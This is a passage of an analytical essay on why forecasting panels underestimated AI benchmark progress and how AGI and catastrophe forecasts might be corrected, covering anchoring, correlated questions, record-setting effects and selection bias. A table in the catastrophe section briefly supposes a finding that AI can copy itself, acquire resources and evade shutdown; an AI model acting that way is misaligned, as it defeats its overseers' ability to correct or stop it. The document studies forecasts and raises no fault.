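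Some forecasters made a simpler mistake on a question about the price of computing power. They unknowingly used old data and predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the existing one. Giving them current prices would remove this error, even if they reasoned in the same way.

Discussion may also have lowered the forecasts. The experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, but cut their forecasts during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts may have anchored on the superforecasters' numbers, but they may equally have found the arguments for low spending persuasive.

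Many forecasters also expected gains in training efficiency to slow. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and one team calculated that the same pace would bring the total to 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. According to Hadshar's summary, forecasters who extrapolated the trend ended up above the median, while those at or below it assumed that the trend would slow. One team argued that such high rates usually "revert to the mean".

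The period forecasters projected from seems to have mattered even more for long-range forecasts about AGI. One team that Hadshar quotes said its early and late dates differed mainly because some people projected from very recent trends while others took "the long view" of about 75 years of AI research. Both groups used base rates, but from periods with very different rates of progress.

The LEAP experts' median forecasts of METR's time horizons also imply a slowdown, from doubling about every seven months in 2026 to doubling about every three years after that. This pattern could come from poor intuition about exponential growth or from a considered view that progress will slow, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

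### What reasons did the benchmark forecasters give?

Only a few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey explained any given forecast, so their reasons may not be typical. On RE-Bench, people with middling forecasts relied most on past rates of improvement. Those with high forecasts tended to say that the tasks gave AI systems quick feedback and suited the new reasoning models. Many of those with low forecasts said little more than that they were guessing. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average the tasks allow. They evidently hadn't checked the limit, and they certainly didn't expect scores to stay where they were.

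Forecasts for other benchmarks were often low because the tasks looked hard. On OSWorld, the test of office work on a computer, cautious respondents thought AI would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI points out that a system can do much of the test without the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time. Apparent difficulty also led some forecasters to predict low scores on Cybench, and Lifland to do the same for MATH in 2021.

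Forecasters can't predict a future score well from a task's difficulty unless they know how quickly AI has mastered similarly difficult tasks. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results, suggested checking how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their release. The reader gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the missing last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same as the rise on MATH. One example chosen after the MATH result was known doesn't show that such jumps were common, but a forecaster who knew of it would have had reason to allow for a similar jump on MATH.

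Many of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts used the correct method, extrapolating exponential growth, so their low forecasts don't show that they misunderstood it.

Most of these explanations mention a trend or the difficulty of the task, and few suggest that the forecaster stayed near the current value. But people can settle on a number first and find reasons for it later. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects would probably not have cited the wheel of fortune if asked to justify their estimates. So written reasons are better evidence that a forecaster knew about a trend than that anchoring had no effect.

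### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No published study appears to have randomly varied which scores or trends people see before they forecast AI progress. There is, however, good evidence that presentation affects answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, found that seemingly unimportant changes in a question's framing could change the answers a great deal. It warns that even the combined answer to a question may therefore be a poor guide to the truth. But that finding doesn't show how forecasts would change if people saw a different starting score.

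A better experiment would randomly assign forecasters to different versions of the same questions.

| Explanation | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant high or low number before the question | Forecasts move towards the number |
| Status-quo bias | Whether people know that a series of past values is about AI | People expect too little change whatever the label |
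| Underestimating exponential growth | Past values alone, or the same values with their doubling time | Forecasts rise when people see the doubling time |
| Base rates from slower periods | A long or short history of past scores | Forecasts follow the average pace of the history shown |
| Narrow distributions | Asking for a range, or for the probability of each possible range | Distributions widen but medians stay the same |

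Some of these effects could occur together, so the researchers would need to compare their sizes. If individual forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. LEAP's public sample of about 1,400 is large enough to test two or three of the explanations at once. With its 60 or so superforecasters split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more on a single question, though asking each superforecaster many questions would help detect smaller ones.

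Researchers could measure these effects as soon as the forecasts were in. They would have to wait for the questions to resolve to learn which version produced the most accurate forecasts, but tournament organisers would then know whether to show people the current score alone, the full trend or neither.

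## Could the questions and the small sample explain the misses?

The questions and the small sample explain part of the misses. One advance in language models can raise several scores together, so the XPT's four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent ones. A single paper can also sharply raise a best-ever score. But forecasters could have known most of this in advance, and it doesn't explain errors as large or as persistent as those on MATH.

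### Four surprises or one?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each XPT group gave to the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and at the Olympiad. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying a group's four probabilities would give the chance of all four happening. That chance would be highest if the outcomes were completely dependent, so that the least likely one never happened without the other three. It would then equal the probability of the least likely outcome.

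| Chance of all four outcomes | Superforecasters | Experts | A forecaster who gave each 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003% (1 in 32,000) | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 6% |
| Completely dependent | 2.3% | 8.6% | 50% |

Multiplying four probabilities together gives a small number even for a good forecaster, so the table includes an ideal forecaster whose medians were exactly right. If the questions were independent, the ideal forecaster gave the outcomes about 2,000 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and 31 times the probability that the experts did. If the questions were completely dependent, those ratios fall to 22 and 6. The comparison is a little unfair to both groups, since nobody could have identified the ideal forecaster beforehand.

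The questions depended on each other mainly because a system that reasons well through several steps does better on all four. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training held the MATH record. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt roughly attributes 11 of the 18 points gained on MATH that year to GPT-4's size, more efficient training and additional data. Anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 was likely to forecast too low a score on both tests.

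Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 15% chance that language models will soon reason much better. She gives each of the four outcomes a 60% chance if they do and just over 1% if they don't, so each has a 10% chance overall. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 10,000. Because they all depend on whether models improve, the chance implied by her forecasts is 0.15 × 0.6⁴, or about 1.9%.

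The correlation between any two of her outcomes is about 0.49. For judging her average accuracy, n questions with a correlation of r give as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so her four questions are equivalent to about 1.6. The XPT's questions may have been less correlated than this, because QuALITY tests reading more than calculation and the Olympiad result came after the deadline for the three benchmarks.

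*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of AI forecasters. The 2024 presidential election affected the answers to many questions about American politics in 2025, so a forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of an excellent score. Dependence between questions therefore weakens the evidence from successes too. AI Digest's respondents did well on several benchmarks for 2025, but the benchmark scores also depended on how quickly the same few models improved.

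A group's four numbers also don't describe what any one person believed. Suppose three people forecast two events: the first gives them 10% and 30%, the second 2% and 10%, and the third 30% and 2%. The median is 10% for both events, but nobody gave 10% to both.

Disagreement within a panel also makes outcomes dependent in its combined forecast, even if each person treats them as independent. Suppose nine people give each of four outcomes a 2% chance and a tenth gives each an 80% chance. The product of the medians is about one in six million, but the average of the ten people's joint probabilities is 4%, nearly all of it from the tenth person. An XPT participant who expected fast progress on one AI question probably expected it on the others, so multiplying the group's figures may badly understate how plausible the panel found the combination.

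### How benchmark questions affect forecasts

Some features of benchmark questions tend to make forecasts too low, while others only make outcomes harder to predict.

| Feature | Likely effect | Could a skilled forecaster have allowed for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is the best of many attempts | Forecasts too low | Yes |
| One release near the deadline can decide the outcome | Noise | Yes, with more probability on high scores |
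| The website limits the width of distributions | Ranges too narrow | Only in part |
| Forecasts stay the same after news | Too low after a jump, too high after a lull | Yes, while the question is open |
| Scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off | Too low early, too high late | Yes |
| Developers train for the test | Forecasts too low | Yes |
| Test questions leak into training data | Forecasts too low | In part, since leaks are hard to detect |
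| The set of problems changes | Mostly noise | In part |
| Researchers choose tests that current systems fail | Forecasts too low | Yes |

### The best of many attempts

Steinhardt's questions were about the "highest credibly claimed" score by any system. New models could only raise this record or leave it unchanged, so a forecast of no change could be exactly right or too low, but never too high.

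A record also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose systems score 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points because of differences in training and luck.

| Number of attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 53% |

The typical system is no better in the last row than in the first. Someone who forecasts a typical system's score will guess too low, and the error will grow as more laboratories enter the field, though each additional attempt adds less to it than the one before.

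Companies can exploit this effect. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

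However, repeated attempts can't explain most progress on benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, point out that records set by luck alone would come more and more slowly. If a record is in the top 10% of possible results, it takes about ten attempts to beat it. The new record will be around the top 5%, so the next takes about twenty. With a constant rate of attempts, the gaps between records would eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In the benchmark data, the gaps stay roughly constant or grow slowly. Either the systems are improving or the number of attempts is growing very quickly, and a forecaster has to allow for both.

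### How unusual was Minerva?

Erdil and Sevilla's data also help to judge the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH. The researchers collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured scores in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Their fitted model implies that the first improvement on a new benchmark is typically about 0.21 units. Minerva's rise from 6.9% to 50.3% was 2.6 units, about 12 times as large. Under the model, a first improvement of at least that size has about a 1.6% chance. The crowd's median forecast of 12.7% implied a rise of 0.67 units, about three times the typical improvement. Someone who knew only the history of benchmark records would have had little reason to think that forecast was too low.

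This is only a partial defence of the crowd. Erdil and Sevilla kept only benchmarks with at least eight records, so they probably left out some that one or two huge improvements had nearly solved. The true chance of such a jump may therefore have been higher than in their sample. Several improvements could also have arrived before the deadline. Nobody could have read this analysis in 2021, although the scores behind it were public.

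Minerva's arrival on the last day that counted also shows why a median can mislead. Suppose a forecaster had been certain that some system would reach 50% on MATH within two years, and thought every month equally likely. She would have given a 42% chance of a score of 50% or more within ten months, compared with less than 5% from the crowd. Her median for that date would still have been about 7%, lower than the crowd's, because a median doesn't show how much probability is in the upper tail, where she expected far faster progress than the crowd did.

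A skilled forecaster would therefore have given a distribution with two peaks, one near the current score and another much higher. Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions made this difficult. Raising the limit alone would not have fixed the problem, because a bell curve centred on 12.7% with its 95th percentile at 50.3% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points, which would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero.

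On MMLU, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so the limit could more easily have turned a reasonable forecast into a miss. But it can't explain why the medians were low, because people could still move them.

### Old forecasts and curved trends

Some forecasts look worse than others because people made them much earlier. Barnett's Metaculus question about the best MATH score by 2025 stayed open from December 2021 until the deadline. Its final median was 95.05%, almost identical to the outcome of 94.8%. But OpenAI's o1 had scored about 95% in September 2024, so people answering at the end needed only to know the current record.

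Metaculus' earlier forecasts are a better test than its final one. In August 2023, when the record was 69.6%, its median forecast for 2024 was 88.9%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. The crowd predicted 77% of the rise that followed, a mild underestimate. The XPT's participants had to finish forecasting ten months earlier, without knowing about GPT-4, so comparing their forecasts with Metaculus' final one would mostly measure how much news they had missed.

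If participants don't update their forecasts when they can, those forecasts become too low after a record jumps and too high after a long period without a jump. AI records have jumped often in recent years, so old forecasts on these questions have tended to be too low.

If a score follows an S-curve, straight-line forecasts will also be too low at the start and too high near the end. Suppose a score starts at 6.9% and rises by one unit of log-odds each year, reaching 17% after one year, then 35%, 60%, 80% and 92%. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give only 56% after five years, and extending the third year's gain would give an impossible 109%. This may be one reason why the AI Digest respondents, who started from a score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified after o3, expected too much.

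The Hypermind crowd doesn't seem to have made this mistake in 2021. In log-odds, its forecasts for MATH rise by 0.5 to 0.9 units from each deadline to the next, close to the steady rise in the example. But its forecast for June 2025 implies a rise of about 0.7 units a year, whereas the record rose by about 1.65 units a year through 2024. The crowd apparently had a reasonable idea of the curve's shape but expected progress at less than half the actual speed. Minerva's lucky date can't explain the gap, because one day hardly matters over more than three years.

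### Training for the test

Once a benchmark is popular, developers have reason to train their models for it. To test how much this can help, Singh and colleagues trained models with varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and measured how often each won on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of user questions. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the models' general ability could still have greatly underestimated their win rate on that test.

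Forecasters can account for this, but they sometimes overcorrect. For example, some AI Digest respondents expected companies to train for SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was too high.

Leaked test questions raise scores in a similar way. If a model can solve 60% of a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of it, it will score 68%. Leaks would have had to be very large to explain the whole Hypermind error on MATH in 2022. A model that could really solve 12.7% of the problems would have needed to memorise the answers to a random 43% of the test to score 50.3%. Minerva also gained almost 17 points when it answered each problem many times and its most common answer was used. A memorised answer should come up nearly every time, so such a large gain suggests that the model was working out many of the problems.

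Leaks are an even poorer explanation for the Olympiad result, because the contest has new problems every year. Developers could train models on past problems, but human contestants also practice on them.

Official records can understate what the best available methods could achieve, because of contest rules or a lack of formal testing. The Hypermind contest's rules on training data made the 2023 record on MATH about 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. On MMLU, Steinhardt's review notes that several published techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally tested them. Forecasters who predicted what the best available methods could achieve would therefore have guessed slightly too high.

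Changing the problem sets can raise or lower the outcome, since new problems may be easier or harder. But when a question counts the best score on any set, as FRI's question on LiveCodeBench Pro does, each new set gives models another chance at a high score.

### Which questions and results get attention?

Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current systems, since a test that models already pass can't measure further progress. A new benchmark's first scores often come from only a few attempts by people who haven't yet learned what works, so forecasts are more likely to be too low. On MATH, the first scores came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The record could then rise quickly as more researchers tried, even if AI progress in general didn't speed up. Forecasters knew how new the test was, so they should have expected some of this rise.

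Questions can also end up in a study because of how they resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If that question has already resolved, the answer must be yes, because it can't resolve to no until 2036. They found that at least 3.8% of one set of forecasting questions had resolved early like this, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using only questions that researchers could already resolve whichever way they turned out.

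The XPT's Olympiad question fails this test. FRI asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and studied the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasters did give low probabilities to a win that early, but without the gold-level results that July, the question would probably have stayed open and been left out of the average.

The three benchmark questions had a fixed date, so FRI could have scored them whatever happened. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all three was 0.13% based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 2.3% based on the experts'. If they were dependent, it was at most 7.2% and 21.4%, respectively. Someone who gave each outcome a 50% chance would have given all three a 12.5% chance if they were independent, and at most 50% if they weren't. The superforecasters' forecasts still look too low, while the experts' results are only moderately surprising if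 the outcomes were strongly dependent.

The same rule excludes the virology forecast and the LEAP forecasts for 2030 that AI has already passed, although these may be seriously wrong. It keeps the Hypermind forecasts for 2022 and 2023 and the AI Digest forecasts for 2025, which include both large misses and accurate answers.

People also distort the picture by writing more about large improvements than about the rest. If about one first improvement in 60 is as large as Minerva's, hundreds of benchmarks will produce several that large. Steinhardt chose his four benchmarks before he knew the results, but commentators who cite only MATH are choosing it after seeing them.

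But selective attention can't explain why forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in the 2019 Metaculus tournament, because Prieto analysed every question that had resolved. The choice of difficult benchmarks may have contributed to that underestimate.

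## Should forecasts of AGI and catastrophe be corrected for these misses?

The misses are a good reason to assign a higher probability to AGI arriving early, but they don't show how many years to take off a forecast. They are a weaker reason to raise forecasts of catastrophe, because disagreements about catastrophe are mostly about things other than the speed of AI progress.

### The argument for earlier dates

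Panels predicted that near-term AI capabilities would arrive later than they did. They use the same judgement to forecast AGI, so their AGI dates are probably too late as well, and we should move them earlier.

The first step holds for many language-model benchmarks, though not for all AI forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the XPT's superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected this in 2030. AI reached that level in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

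The second step is sometimes true. The XPT superforecasters, for instance, gave figures that implied a late date for transformative AI, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly, but it grew faster than they expected. If a forecaster's AGI date depends on a number that has turned out wrong, she should recalculate the date.

But long-range forecasts also rely on judgements that no short-range question tests. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years. Long-range judgement can therefore have some value, but skill or bias may not carry over between short and long periods.

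The argument also depends on benchmark scores tracking the abilities named in definitions of AGI. Under the LEAP panel's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Under a definition like this, the date of AGI depends on the hardest occupation. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master nine occupations in 2035 and a tenth in 2050. If AI masters the first nine in 2028 instead, she has made nine large errors, but her date for AGI can still be right. Benchmarks mostly test short tasks with easily checked answers, so they may resemble the first nine occupations more than the tenth. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for instance, models that did very well on written virology questions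 gave novices little help with the practical work.

On the other hand, AI companies don't build a separate system for each occupation. The same few models raised the scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and forecasters underestimated all three. If forecasters misjudged how quickly general-purpose models improve, they have probably also misjudged progress in the harder occupations, by an unknown amount. The benchmark results should therefore move forecast AGI dates somewhat earlier, especially for looser definitions. They are more directly relevant to the XPT's date for its four-condition system, which had to answer questions and solve programming problems, than to LEAP's date.

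### Did accurate forecasters see more risk?

If the people who forecast well in the short run also saw more danger in the long run, that would be a reason to trust the higher risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this with the XPT's 38 resolved questions. It reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

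This result rules out a strong relationship with overall accuracy. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 169 people would usually give a figure between −0.15 and 0.15.

It is much weaker evidence about accuracy on AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other things. Suppose four were about AI, every question counted equally, and scores on different questions were independent. If accuracy on the AI questions correlated at 0.4 with beliefs about AI risk, and accuracy on the others didn't correlate with them at all, the overall correlation would be only about 0.13, which FRI could easily have missed.

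The difference between groups in the XPT is weak evidence that forecasters who predict AI progress more accurately also see a higher risk of catastrophe. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more accurate on the four AI outcomes. But these are only two groups, which differed in many other ways, and specialists may give higher numbers for everything to do with AI. In the AI Digest survey, which was about AI alone, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better than other respondents at predicting benchmarks.

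A correlation near zero also doesn't show whether forecasts need correcting. If everyone on a panel expects AGI 15 years too late, accurate and inaccurate members make the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it. The XPT result is a reason not to favour one camp's risk estimates because of its overall accuracy, but treating the camps equally would not remove a bias they share.

### How far have the forecasts already moved?

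Anyone correcting a forecast has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, since forecasters may have already responded to their errors.

AI researchers gave much earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence after 2022. AI Impacts asked them when there would be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT came out, to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

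A 13-year revision in one year suggests that the earlier forecast was too late or that the answers are unstable. Instability is a serious possibility, given how much the wording of the question changed the answers in 2023.

Older surveys don't show a steady move towards earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's poll, first reported in 2014 and published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found a median estimate of even odds by about 2040 to 2050 and nine-in-ten odds by 2075. The later AI Impacts figure of 2047 falls in the same range, although the two surveys asked different people. If every survey had given earlier dates than the one before, we could reasonably expect the next to do the same and adjust our forecasts now. This record gives much less support for doing so.

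In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because those years depend on that condition, an expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and would reach 50% several years later.

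The panel has not published an earlier answer to compare with this one, but it did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 10 is the rise of humans. In nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most respondents (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

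Metaculus users moved the other way on one question, with their date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone, becoming later between 2025 and July 2026. This may mean that they expected slower progress, but a forecaster's date can also become later without any change in her view of the pace. If she thinks an event has the same chance of happening every month, her median date is always the same distance away, so it moves a year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen.

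### What would change people's minds about catastrophe?

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They worked for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. They tried to find events by 2030 that would change their forecasts of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The median forecast went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

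Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The table shows some of the events Rosenberg and colleagues asked about. Each cell gives the group's median forecast of the chance of the event, then of the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% chance; risk 25% or 22.8% | 1% chance; risk 1% or 0.1% |
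| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% chance; risk 6% or 32% | 3% chance; risk 0.1% either way |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% chance; risk 28% or 17% | 5% chance; risk 1% or 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% chance; risk 25% either way | 20% chance; risk 0.75% or 0.19% |
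| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% chance; risk 40% or 19% | 2% chance; risk 0.2% or 0.12% |

On average, each side would learn most from finding out that people it already trusts had changed their minds. The sceptics also wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour or lethal technology, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

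Progress on skills like those in the benchmarks would hardly change the sceptics' estimates of risk. They gave a 70% chance of success on a question labelled "AI coding", and their median risk was 0.12% whether or not AI succeeded. On a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, the risk was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The sceptics already expected powerful AI. Their median chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

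So most of the gap would remain even if both groups adopted the same AGI date. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that society would respond to warnings, and that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong. Timing still mattered to some of them. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the concerned group, and one sceptic said his view would differ substantially for later centuries.

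Of all the events, learning whether METR makes the finding would most narrow the disagreement between typical members of the two groups, but only by about 5% on average. Most of that narrowing would come from the case where METR doesn't make the finding, which would reassure the concerned group. If METR did make it, the typical pair would disagree more, because the concerned member's estimate would rise from about 23% to 30.5% and the sceptic's only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

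People may not react to these events as they predicted. One question was about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after such events was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17%, below their starting estimate, when they spent an hour. Similarly, FRI's first biology panel expected a virology result to cause a jump in epidemic risk, but the second panel's estimates showed little sign of one.

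LEAP's experts expected faster progress to matter more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures put a rough limit on how much a correction for speed should change risk forecasts. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, ignoring anything in between. Her forecast of the risk by 2100 is then 3.6%. If she doubles the chance of rapid progress to 40% because of the benchmark misses, her forecast rises to 5.2%, an increase of less than half. The rapid scenario is also extreme, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks,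 so a few high test scores alone shouldn't double its probability.

### Three ways to correct a forecast

The simplest correction is to shift the date, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the method. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to take 13 years to reach gold at the Olympiad and experts expected eight, but it took three. We could subtract each group's error from its AGI forecast, which is ten years for superforecasters and five for experts. Or we could assume that AGI will also take the same fraction of the expected time, which is 3/13 for superforecasters and 3/8 for experts.

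| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median year for AGI | 2047 | 2050 |
| After subtracting the Olympiad error in years | 2037 | 2045 |
| After shortening the wait in the same proportion | About 2031 | 2035 |

Both methods treat one mathematics contest as a measure of all AI progress, and the 2022 and 2026 panels had different members. Other questions would give different corrections. Respondents to the 2016 survey of AI researchers had the overall pace about right over the first six years, which would imply no shift in the forecast date. Forecasts of 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified were too high, which would imply a later date.

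A better correction is to give more probability to early dates without assuming that progress will be fast. LEAP's experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it comes this century. Suppose we give an 80% chance to their forecast and a 20% chance to everything taking three-eighths as long as they expect, as the Olympiad gold did. The chance of AGI by 2039 then rises from 25% to about 34%, but the median moves only about three to six years earlier. The 20% is a judgement, and readers more persuaded by the benchmark record can use a higher figure. This method suits the evidence best because the size of the error has varied so much between questions. It also shows the chance that AGI comes early, which people planning for AGI need to know and can't get from a single shifted date.

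The third method is to give more weight to people with good records on AI questions. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued in a comment for deferring to the superforecasters, because an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their predictive record is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. But the superforecasters earned that record mostly on short-range questions about other subjects, and the XPT's experts did better than they did on AI benchmarks.

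Those results are too few to set the weights. Starting with equal weights on the XPT's superforecasters and experts, we would raise the experts' weight to about 98% after the four AI outcomes if those outcomes were independent, but only to between 67% and 80% if one cause determined all four. The weighted average of the two groups' extinction forecasts would then rise from 1.7% to between 2.1% and 3%. This assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting extinction, which nobody has shown. The 2025 laboratory trial would also shift some weight back to superforecasters, who came closest to its results.

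Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy makes more sense for AI capabilities a few years ahead, where they can build up a record on similar questions. It could help a little with AGI dates, but there is almost no basis yet for using it on extinction forecasts.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several that bear on AI:

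- whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists;
- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI;
- US spending on computer research and development;
- labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries;
- the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services.

Questions about temperature, clean energy, public health emergencies and nuclear weapons resolve then too. FRI will be able to test whether people who forecast well eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. The results on the economic questions will also show whether panels misjudge AI's effects as they misjudged its test scores.

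The AGI question will provide much evidence about which group forecasts better only if the answer is yes. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. A no would be almost no evidence for either group, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and experts 91%. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve by 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it is right about AI in 2030.
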